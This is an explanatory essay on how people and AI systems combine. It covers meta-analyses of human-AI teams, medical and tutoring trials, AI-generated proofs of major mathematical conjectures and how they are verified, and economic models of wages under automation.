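Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means the average result in the better group is higher than about 69% of results in the other.

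On the measures in these studies, people working with AI did much better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

It mattered a great deal which member was stronger. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI helped (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding people hurt (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single set of experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

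| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Such a person can change the result only by overruling the AI, so

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of answers overruled × (person's accuracy on those − AI's accuracy on those).

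A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so when a person overrules the AI, exactly one of them is right. Suppose people overruled a fifth of the AI's answers and were right in 40% of those cases. The team's accuracy would be 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or four percentage points, lower than the AI's alone, which matches the loss in the table. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if people are right more than half the time when they do it. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one probably can't do that, but people who know birds can often see that the AI has made a mistake.

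A person who is worse than the machine overall can still help, but only by recognising the cases where the machine is weak, as the amateurs of 2005 could with chess programs. Helping gets harder as the machine improves, because its mistakes become rarer and less obvious, and each unnecessary correction does more harm.

Teams also did better when making something than when choosing between fixed options. In creative work such as writing or making images, they slightly outperformed the better partner working alone (g = 0.19), though this estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and the gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the difference to how naturally creative work divides. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the machine to fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and their answers then had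 to be reconciled.

### Newer studies of teams

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used classification systems older than today's leading models. An AI that can explain itself and answer questions might make a better partner.

So far, people working with AI have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The old and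 new confidence intervals overlap too much to say that teams have got worse.

The agents may have misread some papers, since humans checked only 30 at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it must be well behind the best of December 2026. If stronger machines are harder for people to improve on, the average for current models could be lower still.

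Teams did better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the job. That fits the explanation from 2024, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, and nobody has tested the idea directly on a large scale.

Some teams of people and machines do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation program made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the program with a person and the program with a language model. This shows that a person who makes the final decision can improve the result, at least in a task where neither the person nor the machine is far ahead of the other.

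### Two medical results

Two medical results from 2026 seem at first to conflict. In one, an AI system working alone did far better than doctors. In the other, doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it.

The first system is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests and argue before settling on an answer. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

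The physicians were generalists, and TechCrunch objected that a real hospital would give such cases to specialists or to a team, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The test was also a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Despite these limitations, a gap of 47 percentage points is large enough that a generalist with the same case notes should be very reluctant to overrule the system.

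Gommers and colleagues reported the second result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the program marking suspicious areas.

In one trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

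The two studies do not conflict, because they tested different things. The published study compared MAI-DxO with unaided doctors, so it can't show how well a doctor would do with the machine's help. In the Swedish trial, no group of scans was read by the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the program or held it back. Only the Swedish trial shows a benefit to real patients, and that benefit came from dividing the work, using the program to decide where the radiologists should concentrate rather than to give them a finished diagnosis to accept or reject.

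### Doctors who get used to AI

Even when people work well with a machine, they may be losing the ability to work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before, and in 22.4% after, when they were using AI for some of their other patients. The rate fell by about a fifth, even though each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

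The likely explanation is that doctors who expect the screen to alert them search less carefully. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may only have lost a habit of attention that they could soon recover.

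Few people mind that engineers have forgotten how to use slide rules, but losing a skill matters more in medicine because the system may be unavailable or wrong, and then the doctor is the only safeguard. The formula for overruling also applies here, since a doctor whose judgement has declined will be worse at spotting the machine's mistakes.

### Students who never learn the skill

Unlike experts, students could have AI do their work before they have learned to do it themselves. Recent trials of AI in teaching have produced sharply conflicting results.

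The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to teach with or without an AI assistant in autumn 2025. The provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without access in other sections of the same course. Their recorded participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

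Only about 15% of the students who had access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, found that these figures, which come from the study itself, are a serious problem for the view that students were letting a machine think for them. The requests do seem to fit that view, since about 74% were for information, explanations or solutions and only 0.7% asked for feedback on a student's own work.

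If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15). A loss that size would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is hard to believe when many students opened the tool only once. Perhaps instructors taught differently because they had an assistant, or perhaps the 15 who received it happened to grade more strictly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using an AI tutor makes students learn less. It also tested little tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward an answer instead of supplying one.

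A larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors, coaches that ask questions, and simulated business meetings. The trial covered 7,200 students and measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. The courses were mostly in applied technical subjects, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

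Teachers in Sierra Leone led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. According to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, and the stronger pupils gained most. Google was testing its own product, so independent replication would be valuable.

One obvious difference between these trials and the one in Maryland is the teacher's role. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, and most instructors in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. At Maryland, the assistant was mostly optional and answered questions directly.

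In an earlier experiment in Turkish high schools, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot that gave answers, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. Both chatbot groups did much better during practice than the pupils without AI. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had been given hints scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

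Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning, though. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took unaided, and the advantage lasted at least a week. Their essays were hardly any better. A chatbot's explanation can evidently teach facts and concepts to someone who is trying to learn them, but a pupil with a page of exercises to finish has more reason to copy the answer.

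The same distinction helps explain why Go players improved while the Polish doctors seem to have got worse. Professional players study with AI but have to compete without it, so they gain nothing from a move they can't find for themselves. The doctors had AI beside them while they worked, and nothing required them to keep searching as hard as before. A hospital could copy the Go players by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking how each doctor does, but the doctors would probably miss some growths that the AI would have found.

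## What do mathematicians do when AI proves the theorems?

Go professionals could carry on after AlphaGo because their job is to beat one another. Mathematicians lack this protection because, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, once a machine proves a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. In the second half of 2026, machines solved many of the best-known problems in mathematics. It is now the best-documented case of a field where people are no longer the main source of new results.

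### The scale of the change

To measure the change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had recently been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

Counting mentions measures how famous a problem is, which is only loosely related to how much its solution matters. It also leaves out new theories, which many mathematicians value at least as highly as solutions to old problems. METR (2026) called the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists a crude metric. But no plausible flaw in the ranking could explain a jump from four in a year to 32 in half a year.

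Counterexamples, which can depend more on searching than on insight, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in a collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model produced a result on roughly 9% of them. By the company's count, 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total would be about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

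### Three results and who did what

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots. A straight row gives eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, shortened it and commented on it in a companion paper, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

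The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting y² from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original one.

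On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he said Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and Claude Fable's work had led to the counterexample. They confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

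Checking the map was easy, since anyone with a computer can multiply out the determinant, but it was harder to see why it worked. The next day Terence Tao worked through the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on his blog, What's new. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen have since explained, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, why the map contains the combinations of variables it does, but not why those combinations have the coefficients they do.

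The third result concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of laying cable between each pair, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects them all. The best earlier algorithm that used no random choices took very slightly longer than linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the input. Whether such an algorithm could run in linear time had been an open question for decades.

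On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that achieves it. According to their account, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

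In each case, people posed the problem, a machine supplied the main idea, and people helped check the answer or make sense of it. Some of these jobs will last only as long as people do them better than machines. Others depend on what people want, so better machines would not remove them, just as stronger chess programs have not stopped people from wanting to play chess.

### Choosing the problems

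Posing a good question takes work. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had to choose the most sensible version of any problem Erdős had worded ambiguously (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Sometimes people also work out in advance why the answer matters. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials and proved that, if it was true, quantum computers could have no dramatic advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no questions about random data. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) describes how an AI proved the conjecture 17 years later. The conclusion about quantum computers followed immediately, because Aaronson and Ambainis had already proved that it would.

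Machines can pose questions too. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch lists possible ways of writing a paper, including one in which AI supplies both the questions and the answers. Nobody seems to have measured how good such questions are. METR found that models were poor at a related task, designing tests of AI, though they are improving. If people are still better at choosing problems, it is because they are more skilled at it, and they could lose that advantage.

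Mathematicians would still find some theorems more interesting than others. A model might predict which ones will interest them, perhaps better than they could, but it would still be predicting their interest. People would have no reason to ask for the answer to a question that nobody cares about.

The companies that own the strongest models now make some of these choices. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, and that nobody could enforce a rule against using AI on them. He is probably right about enforcement. But a mathematician who wants a particular question answered still depends on access to a strong model, or on its owner deciding that the question is worth running the model on.

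### Checking the proofs

Lean, the most widely used proof checker in these projects, now does much of the checking, which was once the most obvious job for people to keep. A person or a machine writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. The Lean community still certified it within a day, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Certification usually takes months for a result of this importance, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

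Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which have no negatives. A careless statement about subtraction could therefore be provable but not mean what the author intended. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

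Comparing the statement that was proved with the original question is much less work than reading the proof, since a problem that fills a few lines can have a proof that fills thousands of pages. But the comparison requires someone who knows what the question meant. AI can help with this too, so checking depends mostly on ability, and people have less and less checking to do.

Machines also check human work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, news appeared of a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett recounts that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A journal's two or three referees could hardly have checked the proof this thoroughly.

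### Understanding them

Until recently, a correct proof usually came with an understanding of it, because somebody had to understand the proof to write it. A machine can produce a correct proof that nobody yet understands. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

Moshkovitz had the same experience with the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. She had worked toward a proof for most of her career, and OpenAI's October release contained one. In messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse*, she called the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a completely new and bizarre code, and the details she needed were scattered throughout the text, so she had to ask an AI model to collect them.

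In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, used a trick he had relied on in his own papers. Some of these proofs may be much easier to absorb for mathematicians with the right background.

Part of the difficulty is the way machines write proofs. Mathematicians shorten their arguments by proving a useful fact once, as a lemma, and then reusing it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that had all such shortcuts removed. AI-written proofs reached 31% of the shortening available to them, compared with 73% for proofs in mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Better training may well close this gap.

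Whether the gap matters depends on what mathematics is for. The geometer William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, quoted in Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By this standard, a proof that nobody understands achieves very little, even if it is correct. Thurston thought this explained why mathematicians were unhappy with the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Few doubted the theorem, but they wanted to know why it was true.

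In the 1970s, Thurston proved results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject and advised students to stay away. He did not believe he had exhausted the subject, and he partly blamed the way he had written up his results. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into passing on his ways of thinking. If one unusually productive person could drive other mathematicians out of a field, AI systems could do the same in many fields at once.

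People often use facts they don't understand. Number theorists had proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and they can now drop the "if" without reading the proof. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of cases, though its result still depends on three published theorems. So knowing that a theorem is true is very useful even to people who can't follow the argument. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the harder question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. The community could use the result, but none of its members could say which other problems the same idea might solve.

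Aaronson gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them, some of them useful. But he adds that this holds only if people don't also leave it to AI to apply the ideas. Thurston's case for understanding holds even if they do, because a machine's understanding of something can't satisfy a person's wish to understand it.

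### Explaining them

Mathematicians can delegate explaining a proof more easily than understanding it. Within days of the Riemann announcement, a team at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems had written under his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that marks exactly which steps are taken on trust. People decided what needed explaining and judged the results, but AI did much of the writing.

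Tao still finds AI exposition uneven, with models dwelling on trivial steps and hurrying past the new ideas. He also worries that it could become too smooth, hiding where the difficulties lie. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled, and therefore where they should slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and so came to understand how Bourgain thought. A student who can ask an AI to simplify every hard passage may miss that understanding, much as the Turkish pupils who got answers from a chatbot learned less from their exercises.

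In 2000 Ted Chiang published a short story in *Nature*, in the form of an editorial, about a world where enhanced minds have left ordinary scientists far behind. The scientists no longer do original research but interpret what the enhanced minds have found, and the editorial defends this as worthwhile work. Adriazola's and Rubinstein's projects look much like it. But Chiang's scientists have to puzzle out the discoveries, whereas mathematicians can keep asking the machine for explanations until they understand. If the explanations become good enough, people won't be needed as interpreters either, though they would still read the explanations.

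In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) similarly expects papers to serve mainly to help people understand mathematics, while a shared machine records what has been proved.

### Vouching for them

Someone also has to take responsibility for a result. Tao proposes that authors should publish a theorem only if they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He writes that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This rule would have kept the Riemann proof out of the journals on the day it appeared, even though the theorem was already certain.

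STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to Tao's rule for 2027. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) quotes the main changes:

- Every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the paper. Submissions are no longer anonymous.
- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- At least one author must present a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work and what is new in it.
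- Authors may use AI, but have to disclose any substantial use.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, thinks the video will show whether at least one author understands the paper, and will slow down anyone who generates papers from a few prompts. He worries that it will disadvantage non-native English speakers.

Submissions rose despite the rules, though they might have risen even more without them. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800. Reviewers' attention is now much scarcer than theorems, since watching all the videos, at 25 minutes each, would take nearly 700 hours.

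Gasarch doubts that the disclosure rule has any purpose. As he understands it, reviewers will not hold AI use against a paper, so he asks what they are supposed to do with the information. Disclosures can also leave it unclear who had the ideas. For example, *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra".

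Hiring committees have long used papers as evidence of talent, so they need to know what mathematicians do when AI proves the theorems. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones, and test much more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. A committee could do this by having the candidate explain a proof at the blackboard. Fortnow thinks these guidelines are reasonable for departments to follow. He expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully once committees start judging those disclosures, and he suspects that AI already writes many recommendation letters.

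A blackboard talk tests understanding, which is a different talent from finding proofs. Someone who would never have discovered the spanning tree algorithm might explain it beautifully. If Thurston was right that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, hiring committees should always have rewarded that ability. If a department wants to hire whoever will produce the most new theorems, the talk is a less relevant test, and human candidates also become less relevant as AI proves more of the theorems.

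Fortnow also suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, so even the examiner would not have to be human. Responsibility is different because it depends on whom people are willing to hold to account. A university can dismiss a professor who vouches for a false result, but it has no comparable way to penalize a model.

### What comes next

The most famous open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all experts believe the answer is no, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. There was still no proof in early December 2026.

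On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is a version of the P versus NP question about formulas built from addition and multiplication, and researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP itself. Aaronson raised his confidence that P differs from NP from 95% to 96%. He had lowered it from 97% after AI systems refuted a related conjecture that he had expected to be true. He wrote on 24 November that a proof that P differs from NP might come the next day or in a year, and that nobody knew. A day later he wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off.

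Fortnow also believes that P differs from NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) he held to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

Fortnow's reason is weaker than it would have been a year earlier. The machine that proved the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that Moshkovitz had not imagined after years on the problem, so the lack of a promising human approach is now a poorer guide to what a machine will find. But success on a warm-up problem doesn't guarantee success on P versus NP, and known theorems rule out several natural ways of attacking it. Aaronson has only a feeling about the date, though the events of the autumn give it some support.

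If Fortnow is right, people and machines will both be stuck on at least one great problem, and a human idea could still lead to the solution. But the proof may be another enormous file of Lean code if Aaronson is right, and complexity theorists will then spend years working out why it works.

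## Would human thinking still earn a living?

Complexity theorists who spend years working out why a machine's proof is correct will need someone to pay them, as will everyone else whose thinking a machine can do better. Economists have a reason to think someone would pay, called comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A party that is worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at and trading for the rest.

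### Two tasks and one machine

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or answer 100 customer complaints, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten complaints. If the person spends the hour answering ten complaints, the machine has six more minutes, enough to draft ten more contracts. The person's hour of work therefore adds ten contracts, although the person could have drafted only one. An employer gains by hiring the person at any hourly wage below the cost of six minutes of machine time.

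This works only if machine time is scarce. If the employer could start a second machine for almost nothing, saving six minutes would be worth almost nothing too. The example also shows only that both sides can gain from a deal. That could be true at four dollars a day, so it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on.

Hiring someone takes effort as well. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison in which people are to advanced machines as ants are to people. Some argue that trade would be worthwhile even then, because a machine's time always has other uses. But people don't hire ants, partly because ants can't follow instructions. People can, but if the machine needed seven minutes to explain the complaints and correct the replies, it would do better without the person.

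### How high a wage could go

An employer won't pay more for an hour of thinking than the cheapest substitute costs. If 50 cents of computing can do the same work, a person can earn at most 50 cents for that hour, plus whatever extra buyers will pay for work done by a human. In the example, the wage limit is 50 cents an hour when machine time costs $5 an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day.

The limit can also be high. If drug companies and laboratories bid the price of machine time up to $500 an hour, the same six minutes cost $50. The person's wage can then rise to $50 for the same work, because the machine's time is worth more in other uses.

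If computing were expensive, companies would build more of it, which would tend to bring the price back down. The price would stay high only if something computing depends on, such as chip factories or the electricity supply, was hard to expand. Expensive electricity would also raise the cost of living, so a $50 wage might buy less than it does now.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, turned this limit into a model of the whole economy. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. People also value supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature,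 but the economy could keep growing without more of it.

In the model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work because, Restrepo argues, the number of people is fixed while the number of machines grows. People can still specialise in whatever they are least bad at, as comparative advantage suggests, but there are eventually too few of them to do all of that work. Suppose that every new contract leads to a complaint. As machines draft more contracts, people can't keep up with the complaints, so machines have to answer some of them too. The price of answering a complaint then depends on what it costs to have a machine do it, and so does the pay of anyone who still does the job.

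Total output is then what all the computers produce plus what people add, and people add only as much as the computing they save. Workers in supplementary jobs that employers have not automated earn less than the limit, because employers would automate any such job that paid more.

Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so together the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion would take another 16 to 23 doublings of computing power. Labour's share could be at most a half at that point, and the next three doublings would cut the maximum to a third, a fifth and a ninth. So even after machines could do everything, people might earn a large share of income for years, because there weren't enough computers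 to replace them all. More efficient software would shorten that period.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay can never fall below what it would be in an economy with no computing. If the wider economy paid some workers less than they could make by producing things for one another in a zone without AI, moving them there would raise total output. That is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. An average wage of 50 cents could therefore last only if 50 cents bought as much as the old wage did.

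That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers workers only as a group, so translators could lose most of their income while nurses gained. The zone would also need farmland and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. He also compares the future with an economy that has no computers, whereas today's workers already earn more because they use them. Pay could therefore fall a long way before it reached his floor.

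### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines learn to do simple tasks first and more complex ones later. In this model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If machines took over nine of ten tasks overnight, all workers would have to compete for the tenth, and their pay would fall. If companies then built enough machines to expand the other nine, they would need much more of the tenth, and pay would rise again.

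Future wages depend on how many very complex tasks there are. If there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, people will have something scarce to offer and wages can rise forever. If those tasks run out, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse to what the same work pays when a machine does it.

Korinek describes the main simulations in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). With business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year. If machines master every task within 20 years, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If they do so within five years, people and computers become interchangeable very quickly. If progress slows after a burst of automation, wages eventually start growing again.

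A collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee, because Korinek and Suh compare wages with those of workers who already have machines to help them. Restrepo's model includes a similar fall. If software limits automation, a profession's pay can rise while machines take over its easier tasks, because the remaining work is scarce, and then drop suddenly when machines learn the last task. If computing power limits automation, the change is more gradual.

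*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model by allowing physical work to be more expensive to automate than mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. If physical jobs stay expensive enough to automate, labour keeps a positive share of income however much computing there is. But workers would earn that share through physical work, which would be little help to an accountant who can't retrain as a roofer.

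| Model or scenario | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Limited by the cost of computing; in total, no lower than in an economy without computers | Falls to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, harder tasks never run out | Can rise forever | Can stay above zero |
| Korinek and Suh, machines master every task | Rise at first, then collapse | Falls to zero |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Supported by physical work | Stays above zero |

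The models' predictions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what machines will be able to do. If superintelligence in Bostrom's sense arrives, it becomes hard to believe that people could always move on to harder mental tasks, since machines would be better at those too.

### Work that people want a person to do

People sometimes pay for work because a person does it. Computing can't supply such work, so the work's price has no limit like the 50-cent one. If buyers always spent a tenth of their income on it, labour would receive at least a tenth of all income, and pay for the work would rise as the economy grew.

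Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for anything a machine lacks. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI, as good as the best therapists, were always available, and whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". The answer is probably no when the treatment is what matters. But a frightened patient might accept the machine's diagnosis and still want a person at the bedside. Care could employ a great many people to provide that company. However, insurers and governments pay for much of it, and they may refuse to pay extra for company if it makes no difference to the medical results.

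The premium for human work is safer in sport and performance, because the audience comes to see what a person can do. Chess kept its audience for this reason. But millions of people can watch the same champion, so a few players earn most of the money, and nearly everyone else plays for fun. Live music and theatre spread the income a little more widely, since a singer can be in only one place at a time.

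People may also want a human to represent them. Union members might prefer a negotiator who has done their job and whom they can vote out, even if a machine would get them a slightly better deal. Parliaments and unions need only so many representatives, though, and machines could do most of the preparation. (Whether the representatives would still hold any real power is a separate matter.)

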